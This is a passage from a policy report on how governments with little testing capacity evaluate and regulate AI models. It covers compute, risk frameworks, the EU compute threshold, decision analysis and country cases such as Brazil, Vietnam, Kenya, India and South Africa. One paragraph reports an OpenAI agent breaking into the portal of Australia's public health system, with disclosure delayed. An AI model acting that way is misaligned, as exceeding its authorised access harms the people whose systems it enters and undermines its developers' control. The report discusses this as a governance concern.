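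The public testers differ most in how much of the process they control. Singapore and the United Kingdom have led joint tests and built widely used testing software, Moonshot and Inspect respectively. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated compute. India has a national AI programme far larger than anything Kenya could afford, but it has no say in how the network tests Indian languages.

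### Whether more compute would help

Some evidence suggests that a lack of compute holds testers back. Adan and colleagues cite a UN Development Programme estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Two large African benchmarking projects, AfroBench and IrokoBench, depended on free credits from several companies, and neither documents access to compute after the project. A team that depends on free credits can test a model but may be unable to test its successor.

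Other projects had few resources. A South African team built SAfriSenti, a test of how well models recognise sentiment in African languages, with university computers and some rented machines. The team had no outside funding but controlled the design, the data and the publication. Its main limit was its reliance on volunteers to label the text. Faruna wrote the Nigerian safety test alone, using the UK institute's free software and paid access to Gemini. The test's main faults were that it had too few prompts and no reviewers who spoke all four languages, which more chips would not have fixed.

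Many rich countries also lack the expertise to assess frontier models, which is the strongest evidence that compute is not the main constraint. Almost any of them could pay $112,000 for the agent test in the table, or rent 16 chips to study an open model's internals, so something other than the price of compute must be stopping them.

A shortage of staff is a more likely explanation, and a harder problem for developing countries to solve. The United Nations panel finds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with technological change. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers work abroad. An institute in Nairobi has to compete for testers with foreign companies that pay much more, and can lose the person who understood last year's test.

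Even with good testers and money, a government may not get access to a model's weights or to the model before release, because the developer can refuse. A large market such as the EU can make access a condition of sale, but a developer could leave Rwanda with little loss of revenue. Rwanda's ministry might get further as a customer, because Anthropic has already signed an agreement with it. The ministry could ask for fixed model versions, notice of updates and permission to publish its test results, all without owning any chips.

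## Competing risk frameworks and the evidence needed to judge them

A ministry with good test results still has to decide which failures matter and what to do about them. Experts and governments disagree about which risks deserve attention first and about which instruments (laws, standards or voluntary guides) address them best. These disputes are separate, because two officials who both put medical errors first can still disagree about whether to license AI models or inspect clinics.

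### Which risks come first

Some researchers give priority to catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. In April 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Stuart Russell and other scientists met at the Royal Society in London. In a joint statement, they warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill and no state backing could gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The argument for acting early is that governments cannot learn by trial and error from an irreversible disaster.

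Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for an industry slowdown and third-party evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had already written much of this into law.

Others start with harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and fraud. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, also object to the badly paid work behind AI training, the industry's use of minerals, land, energy and water, and the impunity of large corporations. They want governments to invest in global public compute and to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which rich countries carry more of the burden. Testing a model can reveal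 discriminatory answers but not what the workers who labelled its training data earned.

A third group worries most about missing AI's benefits. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, warns that developing countries risk being left behind unless they invest enough in skills, infrastructure and productive uses of AI. Danish is a programme officer at the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. He also cites Uruguay's statement to the UN General Assembly, made on behalf of the Group of 77 developing countries, that success depends partly on equitable access and shared prosperity.

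Developing countries do not share a single position. Yao and Zhang work in China, and their concerns about cyberattacks differ greatly from the coalitions' concerns about labour and land. In his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, supports tests for dangerous capabilities but also ties safety in the global South to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to compute.

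Most of these people would accept that the other risks are real, but they have to choose between risks when money and staff are short. If a ministry has ten testers and assigns them all to testing for cyberattack risks, none are left to check the advice AI systems give about malaria.

The priorities also require different evidence. Rwandan officials can look for dangerous medical advice in their own clinics, and they can compare clinics with and without AI to see what patients would lose from a ban. But testing whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid may require a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. A government that ranks risks by the evidence it has will therefore tend to give more weight to present harms and benefits, whether or not they are the largest.

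Some incidents belong to more than one risk category. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June 2026, and that the company knew by August but did not tell the Australian government until September. The break-in was far from catastrophic, but it was both a present harm and a developer's failure to control its own system. A health ministry could reasonably care about it without holding any view on whether AI threatens human extinction.

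### How the main frameworks work

A framework affects behaviour most directly when it has a trigger, an event or measurement that requires someone to act. The table compares the current versions of the main texts, with two entries for the EU's AI Act because it has separate triggers for uses and for models. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, UNESCO is the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, and ASEAN is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

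| Framework | Risk it targets | What triggers a duty | Who supplies the evidence | What an authority must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Harm to health, safety or rights, for example in hiring or policing | Supplying or using a system for a listed purpose | Mostly the provider | Technical documents, test results, human oversight |
| EU AI Act: most capable models | Harm on a large scale | Over 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, high-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision | The provider, plus any tests by the Commission | Compute estimates, safety tests, incident reports |
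| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any risk over a system's life | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to it | The organisation using it | Whether records match practice |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Technical faults, harmful uses, wider social effects, loss of control | Nothing by itself; separate laws impose duties | Developers, service providers and users | The system's use, intelligence and scale |
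| Companies' frontier safety frameworks | Mainly catastrophic misuse and loss of control | The company's finding that a model has reached a dangerous capability | The company, sometimes with outside testers | Results without safeguards, and how well the safeguards hold |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Harm to human rights, dignity and the environment | Nothing until a country writes it into law or policy | Governments and organisations assessing themselves | Whether assessments match what happens to people |
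| African Union strategy | Environmental, system-level and structural risks, and risks to African values | Nothing until a member state legislates | Mainly national governments and researchers | Local effects on, for example, water, jobs and languages |
| ASEAN guide | Unfair, unsafe or unexplained decisions | Nothing; it is voluntary | The organisation deploying the system | Its risk assessment and level of human oversight |

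Only the AI Act imposes legal duties by itself, and some of those duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and it will take full effect in 2028.

China's AI safety framework is voluntary, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). China also has binding rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI content, which the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists separately.

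Some governments would find the Chinese framework easier to apply than the EU's compute trigger, because much of the evidence is local. Version 2.0 introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 keeps those three criteria. A health ministry could find out how many hospitals use a system, and for what, without asking how the developer trained it, but judging the system's intelligence would still require tests.

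*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), also reflects the country's position in the chip trade. It lists supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety. Staff at a Rwandan hospital that lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June would probably recognise that risk. Such a cut-off would not fit easily into the EU's definition of systemic risk, which covers harm from what the most capable models can do.

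Few countries could write such a document with their own experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that contributors to version 2.0 included leading Chinese research laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. Their involvement adds technical knowledge, but it also lets companies influence the standard that regulators may later apply to them.

Companies have even more control over their own frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most such measures remain voluntary. The company generally decides which capability counts as dangerous, runs the test and chooses how to respond to the result. It also knows the model best and can change its rules faster than a legislature can change the law.

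At the White House in September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that recommends outside audits. The auditor would report to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg said would be each company's own board. Görgen objects that no public authority would receive the reports. A regulator in Nairobi would therefore have no better access to the evidence than before.

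UNESCO offers governments two assessment tools, which the World Internet Conference describes as complements to the recommendation. The readiness assessment examines a country's preparedness, and the ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI project. Both could help a ministry ask better questions, but a ministry that assesses itself might overlook its own weaknesses.

None of the major frameworks defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets the limit, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). In the earlier example, a model with no failures in 3,000 trials has a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. That is enough to pass if the limit is 1 in 500, but the test is too small if the limit is 1 in 10,000. Without a limit, officials could argue for either conclusion after seeing the result.

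*Bounding the Black Box* also cites the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that providers under the AI Act largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Copying the Act's wording would therefore not give another country an independent source of evidence.

### What 10²⁵ operations can and cannot show

The EU imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that lead to this classification if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of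 Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

Training compute serves as a proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute have usually performed better, and capability in turn serves as a proxy for possible danger. The advantage of measuring compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, while most capability tests require a working model.

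A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just cross the threshold. Training it would take a tenth of the compute in the earlier training example, so renting the chips would cost $14 million to $42 million. The proposed national model for Brazil or Mexico would use less than a third of the compute set by the threshold.

The threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would soon pass it. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year over that period, the compute used for leading models increased more than thirtyfold. A threshold that once covered only frontier models would now also cover many that are well behind the frontier.

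Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because a developer can reach the same capability with less compute and stay below the threshold. The threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models and still miss some dangerous ones. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but Bertuzzi found that it had not committed to doing so.

Training compute also doesn't capture how much a trained model improves when it computes for longer before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it examined bases duties on the compute used to run a model. One of them, a US reporting rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, no longer exists.

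To verify the number, an inspector can start from the hardware or from the model. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's research centre, discusses the limits of both methods. In simplified form, they are:

hardware estimate = chips × time × maximum speed × share of that speed achieved

model estimate = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

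Suppose an inspector knows that a developer used 3,000 H100s for 100 days. If the chips ran at 35% of their maximum speed, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, just under the threshold, but at 45% it is 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over it. The inspector cannot tell which percentage is right by counting chips or looking at the building.

The model estimate can be even further off. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 17 trillion tokens, training takes about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. An inspector who counted every parameter would get a figure twenty times higher. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but usually only the developer knows how much text it trained on.

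Even the EU relies on developers to estimate their compute and explain their method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check whether reported compute is accurate or whether developers have disclosed all relevant training runs. Developers could also avoid a threshold by spreading training across several places or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

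The EU can at least put pressure on developers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Rwanda has no such unit, no authority to enter a data centre in Texas and, as a small market, little leverage over developers. Its parliament could adopt the same threshold, but its regulator could seldom check whether a developer had crossed it.

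The threshold is a poor guide to harm from small models. The models that gave harmful medical advice in Hausa had at most 9 billion parameters. Even if the largest had trained on 17 trillion tokens, it would have used less than a tenth of the threshold compute. For such models, a clinic's intention to use one is a more useful trigger than the amount of compute used to train it.

Some specialised models below the compute threshold could also cause very serious harm. ESM3, a biology model that generates proteins, used about 10²⁴ operations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, because the law allows a decision based on other criteria. Only one of the criteria in the Act's annex concerns compute, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). But someone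 would have to notice the model and assess it, and a simple threshold is supposed to avoid that work.

The number of users is another possible criterion. A slightly biased model can do a lot of damage if millions of people rely on it, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure a model's reach. A country could often collect user figures from its own hospitals and phone companies. But it should be careful about borrowing the EU's classification, because the legal definition refers to significant effects on the EU market. A model with 20 million users in East Africa and hardly any in Europe might not qualify.

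### What to do when experts disagree

Suppose a government must choose between no regulation and a strict regime. Without regulation, harm costing $100 million occurs with probability *p*, so the expected cost is 100*p* million dollars. The strict regime costs $10 million and prevents the harm completely, so it is cheaper if *p* is above 0.1.

One expert puts the probability at 0.01 and another at 0.3. Officials who agree on every cost will still make opposite choices depending on whom they believe. Knowing in advance whether the harm would occur would let them pay for strictness only when they needed it, at an expected cost of 10*p*. The most that this knowledge can be worth is therefore:

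value of knowing the truth = min(10, 100*p*) − 10*p*

| Probability of harm | Expected cost without regulation | Cost of strict regime | Cheaper choice | Value of knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | No regulation | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | Equal | 9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 10 | Strict regime | 7 |

At 0.1, either choice has an expected cost of 10. Perfect knowledge would reduce that by 9, to 1. Evidence is worth the most here because the officials have no other reason to prefer one choice.

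Research might tell officials which expert has the better estimate, even though they will never know the future perfectly. If they initially trust both experts equally, they average the two estimates to get a probability of 0.155 and choose the strict regime at a cost of 10. If research then settled the dispute, their expected cost would be 1 in half the cases and 10 in the other half, or 5.5 on average, so the research would be worth 4.5.

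A test is worth less if it makes mistakes. Suppose a test flags 80% of the cases in which harm would occur and clears 80% of the rest. It is worth 5.4 to officials who initially put the probability of harm at 0.1. If both figures are only 60%, its value to them falls to 1.8. It is then worth nothing to officials who start at 0.01 or 0.3, because neither result would change their decision.

A developer's own test could also be worthless if the company would publish a reassuring result whether or not the model was dangerous, because the result would give officials no reason to change their estimate of the risk. They would learn more from a cheaper test whose result the company could not choose or withhold.

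The model treats the costs as known, but people disagree about them too. Someone who fears missing AI's benefits might put the cost of strict rules at 40 because they would delay good medical care. Strict rules would then be worthwhile only if *p* were above 0.4, and even the more worried expert would oppose them. Someone who includes harm to workers or the environment might put the harm well above 100 and support strict rules. Better estimates of *p* would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what should count as a cost.

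Governments also have more than two options. For example, a ministry could allow a model in ten clinics, keep records, and expand its use only if patients do well. This might cost far less than a strict regime and would produce evidence, but it would do little to protect against a disaster that could happen before the ministry reviewed the records.

Averages can also obscure who bears a loss and whether they can recover from it. A 10% chance of losing 100 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 10, but a poor country might be unable to recover from losing 100, so it could sensibly pay more than 10 to avoid the risk. The people who lose access to a useful service because of a rule may not be the people it protects.

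The assumption that strict rules prevent all the harm is especially doubtful for a small country. If a rule prevents only half the harm, it is worth adopting only when *p* is above 0.2. Rwanda could probably prevent much of the harm from a medical model in its own public clinics. A Rwandan law would do much less to stop criminals abroad from using a downloaded model against the country's banks. If it prevented 5% of that harm, it would cost 10 and save only 5, even if the attack were certain. Rwanda would have to spend the money on defending its banks instead, or persuade the governments that can regulate the developers to act.

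## How governments with little testing capacity choose their rules

Few governments choose AI rules by estimating the probability of harm. A ministry that cannot test the models its clinics use, or tell which experts to believe, may instead copy a foreign law, accept the terms of a trading partner or lender, take advice from suppliers and donors, follow a regional framework, or delay making rules. Most countries combine several of these approaches.

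| Route | What the government starts with | What it usually gets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a foreign law | A finished text and the debate behind it | A bill within months | The text assumes an enforcement body or a market that the country lacks |
| Meeting terms of trade or finance | The conditions of a buyer, treaty partner or lender | Market access or money | The rules suit exporters or the lender, and may limit inspections |
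| Relying on vendors, donors or consultants | Their staff, templates and test results | A strategy, training, sometimes software | The adviser's interests or scoring system decide the priorities |
| Following a regional text | Principles that neighbouring states have agreed | Shared terms and attention to local concerns | Nothing changes until the country passes its own law |
| Waiting | Existing laws on negligence, privacy and consumers | Time and lower costs | Nobody collects the evidence that would end the wait |

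### Borrowed laws and outside advice

Governments that copy rules usually copy them from the European Union. The spread of EU rules to other countries is known as the Brussels Effect. Okolo and Raji write that the EU's data protection law became a global model this way and that the AI Act is having a similar effect. They also cite critics who argue that developing countries differ from the EU in their social norms, economies and capacity to enforce the rules. A copied law could require companies to send safety reports to a regulator that has no staff to review them.

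Trade gives governments another reason to align with the EU. Suppose 20 Kenyan companies sell AI products in Europe and 500 sell only at home. If Kenya adopts EU-style rules, each exporter saves $50,000 a year by following one rulebook instead of two, for a total of $1 million. Each domestic company spends an extra $5,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million. The rules would have to prevent at least $1.5 million of harm a year to be worth adopting. But each exporter has ten times as much at stake as each domestic company, so officials with no estimate of the harm may hear mainly from exporters.

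Trade agreements can also limit the evidence a regulator can collect. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally stops Mexico from demanding an American company's source code as a condition of sale. It makes an exception for specific investigations, so a Mexican regulator could ask for the code of a system it suspected of causing harm.

Donors influence rules partly through the scores they use to decide where to spend money. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, the most widely used scoring system for national cybersecurity. Assessors have used it more than 120 times in over 85 countries, and its scores influence hundreds of millions of dollars in donor funding. The scores are based on workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, so a government can improve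 its score by passing a data protection law that most citizens have never heard of.

Indexes of AI readiness have similar designs but often produce different results. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven leading indexes that found an average correlation of only 33–47% between them. A government that follows a consultant's advice on how to rise in one index may hardly move in another, and its health ministry could not use either ranking to judge whether a model is safe.

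A supplier knows its own product, so Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic should give the health ministry someone to ask when a model behaves strangely. But a company has little reason to volunteer the results of the tests in which its model did worst. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development agency, says that technology companies have less need to build relationships with small countries than with large markets.

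More competition among suppliers could improve the terms governments get. According to *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026), China, India and the Gulf states are expanding what they offer developing countries. A ministry with three bidders can bargain harder for access to test their systems, although it would have three sets of claims to check.

Regional texts let countries pool expertise. Dozens of experts from across the continent contributed to the African Union's AI strategy, and few countries could assemble such a group alone. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding regional instrument. By July 2025, about 13 of the union's 55 members had their own AI strategies or draft policies. Officials who follow the regional strategy still have to find out how a particular system affects the risks the strategy lists.

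Some politicians defend delaying regulation as a development policy. At China's main AI conference in July 2026, Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that countries first had to be able to seize the technology's opportunities (Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Delay is reasonable for uses that cause small, reversible harms, provided the country records incidents in the meantime.

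### Brazil, Vietnam, Kenya, India and South Africa

Five large developing countries have taken quite different approaches.

| Country | Main instrument and its status | Who shaped it | What it drew on | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023; the Senate passed it in December 2024, and the lower house had not voted by the end of 2025 | A commission of jurists, then senators | Foreign laws, especially the EU's | Rights for people affected by AI; payment for authors whose work trains it |
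| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Risk tiers like those in the EU | A state fund for AI; extra time for health, education and finance |
| Kenya | National strategy for 2025–2030; binding rules in draft | The government with foreign donors; a professional society wrote a separate 2023 bill | General ethical principles | The 2023 bill would license AI and robotics |
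| India | Voluntary guidelines since November 2025; binding rules on labelling AI content since February 2026 | A committee led by an engineering professor | Principles from a central bank committee | Preference for existing laws over a general AI law |
| South Africa | Draft policy withdrawn in 2026; a new draft is due no earlier than March 2027 | Communications department | A reference list that included invented sources | Emphasis on fairness to future generations |

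Brazil studied other countries' AI rules carefully before borrowing from them. The jurists who drafted its AI bill spent most of 2022 holding hearings and researching the rules in OECD countries. Like the EU's AI Act, their bill bans some uses of AI and puts extra duties on high-risk ones. The research helped them learn how other legislatures regulate AI, but it could not show how often a model gives bad advice in Portuguese. Senators also changed the bill for political reasons before the vote, removing the algorithms that recommend social media posts from the list of high-risk systems.

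Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025, within months of the first public draft. The law requires suppliers to classify their systems by risk and have the high-risk ones assessed. If a hospital supplier puts its product in too low a category, government officials have to catch the mistake. Vietnam could choose this framework without much testing capacity, but it may need that capacity to apply the law.

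Kenya has more experience of international testing than the other four, through its AI safety institute. The Robotics Society of Kenya wrote the 2023 bill before the institute joined any international tests, so that experience had no role in it. The bill would set up a society to promote ethical AI and robotics and would require licences for the technologies. Okolo and Raji cite critics who call its approach narrow and its enforcement weak, and who fear it would hinder innovation. A professional society may understand robots better than most officials do, but its members could also benefit from licences that keep competitors out. Germany's development agency, GIZ, was among the donors that supported the later national strategy.

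India has a large national compute programme but has chosen some of the lightest general rules. Its guidelines adapt seven principles that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India had written for AI in finance, so India borrowed mainly from one of its own regulators. The guidelines also call for a risk classification based on evidence of harm in India, and a national database of AI incidents. If built, the database would give the government information about local incidents that it could not get by copying another country's law.

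South Africa's draft AI policy is the clearest example of a government citing unreliable evidence. The government published the draft on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious". The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the reference list contained invented sources and announced the withdrawal on 26 April, saying the failure had damaged the policy's credibility.

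South Africa's Cabinet approved the withdrawal of the draft AI policy in June so that the department could rework it (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). A government notice dated 12 June made the withdrawal official, according to *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (ITWeb, 2026), which attributes the references to AI hallucination. *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the new version will stay private until Cabinet approves it for comment.

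Malatsi says his side gave the department robust feedback from the first draft (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). But he has also admitted that nobody examined the references closely, according to the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Checking 100 references at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. If 10% were invented, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

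More computing power would not have helped prevent this mistake. South Africa had the only AI-equipped cloud region in Africa in both Oxford censuses, but its government did not do a check that one person could finish in two days with a library catalogue. Public consultation worked well, as journalists found the mistake about two weeks after publication, long before any of the policy could become law.

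The withdrawal also kept South Africa off a World Bank map of countries with a national AI strategy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*. A map like this records whether a strategy exists. If nobody had checked the references and Cabinet had adopted the policy, South Africa would probably have been on the map.

Among these five countries, more compute is not associated with stricter rules or better evidence. Vietnam has a binding law, while India, which has far more compute, has guidelines. Five cases are too few to rule out a weaker effect of compute, especially since politics and legal traditions also influenced each country's choice of rules.

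### What national strategies leave out

Many national strategies suggest that governments unable to test AI models also do not know what part their own countries play in making them. In a November 2026 study, Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with a list of 137 elements of the AI supply chain, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. They recorded which elements each document named, and separately which ones the country's companies or territory supplied.

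Four elements accounted for about a third of all references: public subsidies, standards and governance bodies, rules on where data is held, and national or specialised datasets. About 45 elements, a third of the total, did not appear in any document. Liu and Turobov conclude that policies concentrate on familiar things near the end of the chain, such as language models and investment, and leave out the materials, packaging and networking equipment behind them.

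The study also shows why a country's strategy is a poor guide to what it can do. India's policies name eight talent-related elements, but Liu and Turobov warn that this does not mean India supplies all eight. Malaysia's policies emphasise expanding chip fabrication. Many countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia have companies in only one or two of the chain's 14 layers, however broad their ambitions.

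A mismatch can be reasonable, because a strategy is partly a list of things a country wants and does not have, and a health ministry has no need to cover materials such as helium. Liu and Turobov separate policies that fund, require or restrict something from those that only state an aspiration, which helps readers tell plans from wishes. Their results don't show that poor countries plan worse than rich ones, because the documents that leave out a third of the chain include those of the United States, China and the EU.

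A government that overlooks part of the supply chain can weaken its bargaining position. If Vietnamese officials overlook the chip assembly and testing done in Vietnam, they may not think to ask the companies involved for training or technical help.

### Who takes part in writing rules abroad

Standards and governance bodies are among the elements that national policies mention most, but many of the countries concerned have little part in them. UNCTAD reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. The initiatives date from 2019 to 2024:

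- the OECD's AI recommendation
- the G20's AI principles
- a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- the G7's Hiroshima Process
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the Seoul Declaration
- the Council of Europe's AI convention

That is 61% of the UN's 193 members. The figure comes from a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, so it is more than two years old. It also depends on which initiatives the report counts. These include those of the G7 and G20, which most countries cannot join, but not UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 UNESCO member states adopted in 2021.

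Joining one of the seven initiatives does not necessarily give a government much influence. The count of 118 countries that joined none is better evidence of who was present when other countries wrote their principles than of who can govern AI at home. Rwanda is not among the 118 because it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but signing did not give its health ministry access to any model. Vietnam appears to have joined none of the seven, yet it has a binding AI law.

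Technical standards may matter more than declarations, because they turn a general duty such as "test for accuracy" into a procedure. ISO and IEC jointly run the main international committee on AI standards. National standards organisations can join it as voting members or observers, but a country on the membership list may send nobody to a meeting. The EU is relying on European standards bodies to fill in the details of the AI Act. A country outside Europe that copies the Act and its standards therefore adopts technical choices it had no vote on.

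Sending experts to forums costs far less than buying chips. If a country sends two experts to two meetings a year at $4,000 a trip, travel costs $16,000. The time they spend reading drafts and writing comments is a bigger burden, and a ministry with few specialists may be unwilling to spare it. UNCTAD notes that, among companies, only large ones have the resources to take part in many different forums.

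The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 to try to give every country a place to discuss AI. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting, which was held under a General Assembly resolution (United Nations, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. Either way, far more countries attended than the 75 or so that had joined at least one of UNCTAD's seven initiatives.

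The outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, not a treaty or funded commitments. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes four areas of emerging agreement. Participants broadly accepted that AI's benefits depend on capacity as well as access, that gaps in compute, data and skills determine which countries can govern it, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. The summary leaves open who will pay to close the gaps.

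Agreement on human rights was weaker than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by China and the Group of 77 developing countries, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so a joint statement can hide differences between its members. According to EJIL: Talk!, commitments are most likely on wider access to AI and the ability to govern it.

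Others want the next meeting to produce more. South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for financing and measurable progress. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other routes to international cooperation shrink. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027, and a promise of test access or chip time by then would help a regulator in Kigali more than another statement that the gap exists.

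Countries can also turn to China, which in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. Chen reports that a year later China was courting developing countries with a package centred on training, infrastructure and a bid for greater influence over global AI governance. A country that joined China's efforts could gain trained engineers and cheaper computing, which would help it run and test open-weight models.

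*综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports similar arguments from Song Haitao, who heads a Shanghai AI institute and sits on the UN scientific panel. He told the Dialogue that unequal infrastructure leaves developing countries short of capacity for technical assessment, safety audits and setting standards, and that China is helping to build that capacity. He also presented open-source AI as a way to meet local needs.

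How much this help is worth to a regulator depends on what the training covers. Engineers who learn only to install Chinese models will be useful to hospitals but may not know how to look for failures. A member would gain more independence if it also received developers' full test results, early access to new models and the freedom to publish criticism of them. The same conditions would make sense for an American or European offer.

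### Whether weak enforcement matters more than compute

Governments with little testing capacity have good reason to borrow laws from other countries. A foreign law has already been debated for years, and large companies may already know how to comply with it. Drug regulators in small countries similarly often rely on approvals by larger regulators. Repeating every trial would waste money that they could spend on finding counterfeit drugs.

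Relying on another country's test results can be riskier for AI models than for medicines. A malaria tablet has the same ingredients in Kigali as in London, but a language model may be much less reliable in Kinyarwanda than in English. Rwanda could safely borrow a rule that hospitals must test a model before using it, but it would take a bigger risk by borrowing another country's conclusion that a particular model had passed.

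Some people argue that the choice of framework hardly matters when courts are slow and regulators have no budget. Research by Albayaydh and Flechais on smart homes in Jordan supports part of this argument. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker may not know that a camera is filming her or where she could complain. Albayaydh and Flechais call this the last-mile governance gap, and compare their findings with studies in other countries and 15 published national assessments.

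One of those studies comes from China, which has far more compute than Jordan. It found, from interviews with 26 migrant domestic workers and five agency staff, that data protection law did little to help workers under surveillance in their employers' homes, because the workers could not understand or use the law's enforcement procedures. A small interview study cannot show how common the problem is, but this one shows that plentiful compute does not guarantee enforcement that people can use.

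These studies concern privacy, where the person harmed can sometimes see the camera. Failures in a medical model may be harder to notice, so testing could matter more. A simple formula shows how the two problems interact:

share of harm prevented = coverage × detection × correction

Coverage is the share of harm that the rules address. Detection is the share of that harm that the regulator finds, and correction is the share of the detected harm that it stops. Suppose Country A has weak enforcement and Country B has good courts but almost no testers.

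| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Detection | 30% | 5% |
| Correction | 25% | 90% |
| **Harm prevented now** | **6%** | **3.6%** |
| With perfect coverage | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| With perfect detection | 20% | 72% |
| With perfect correction | 24% | 4% |

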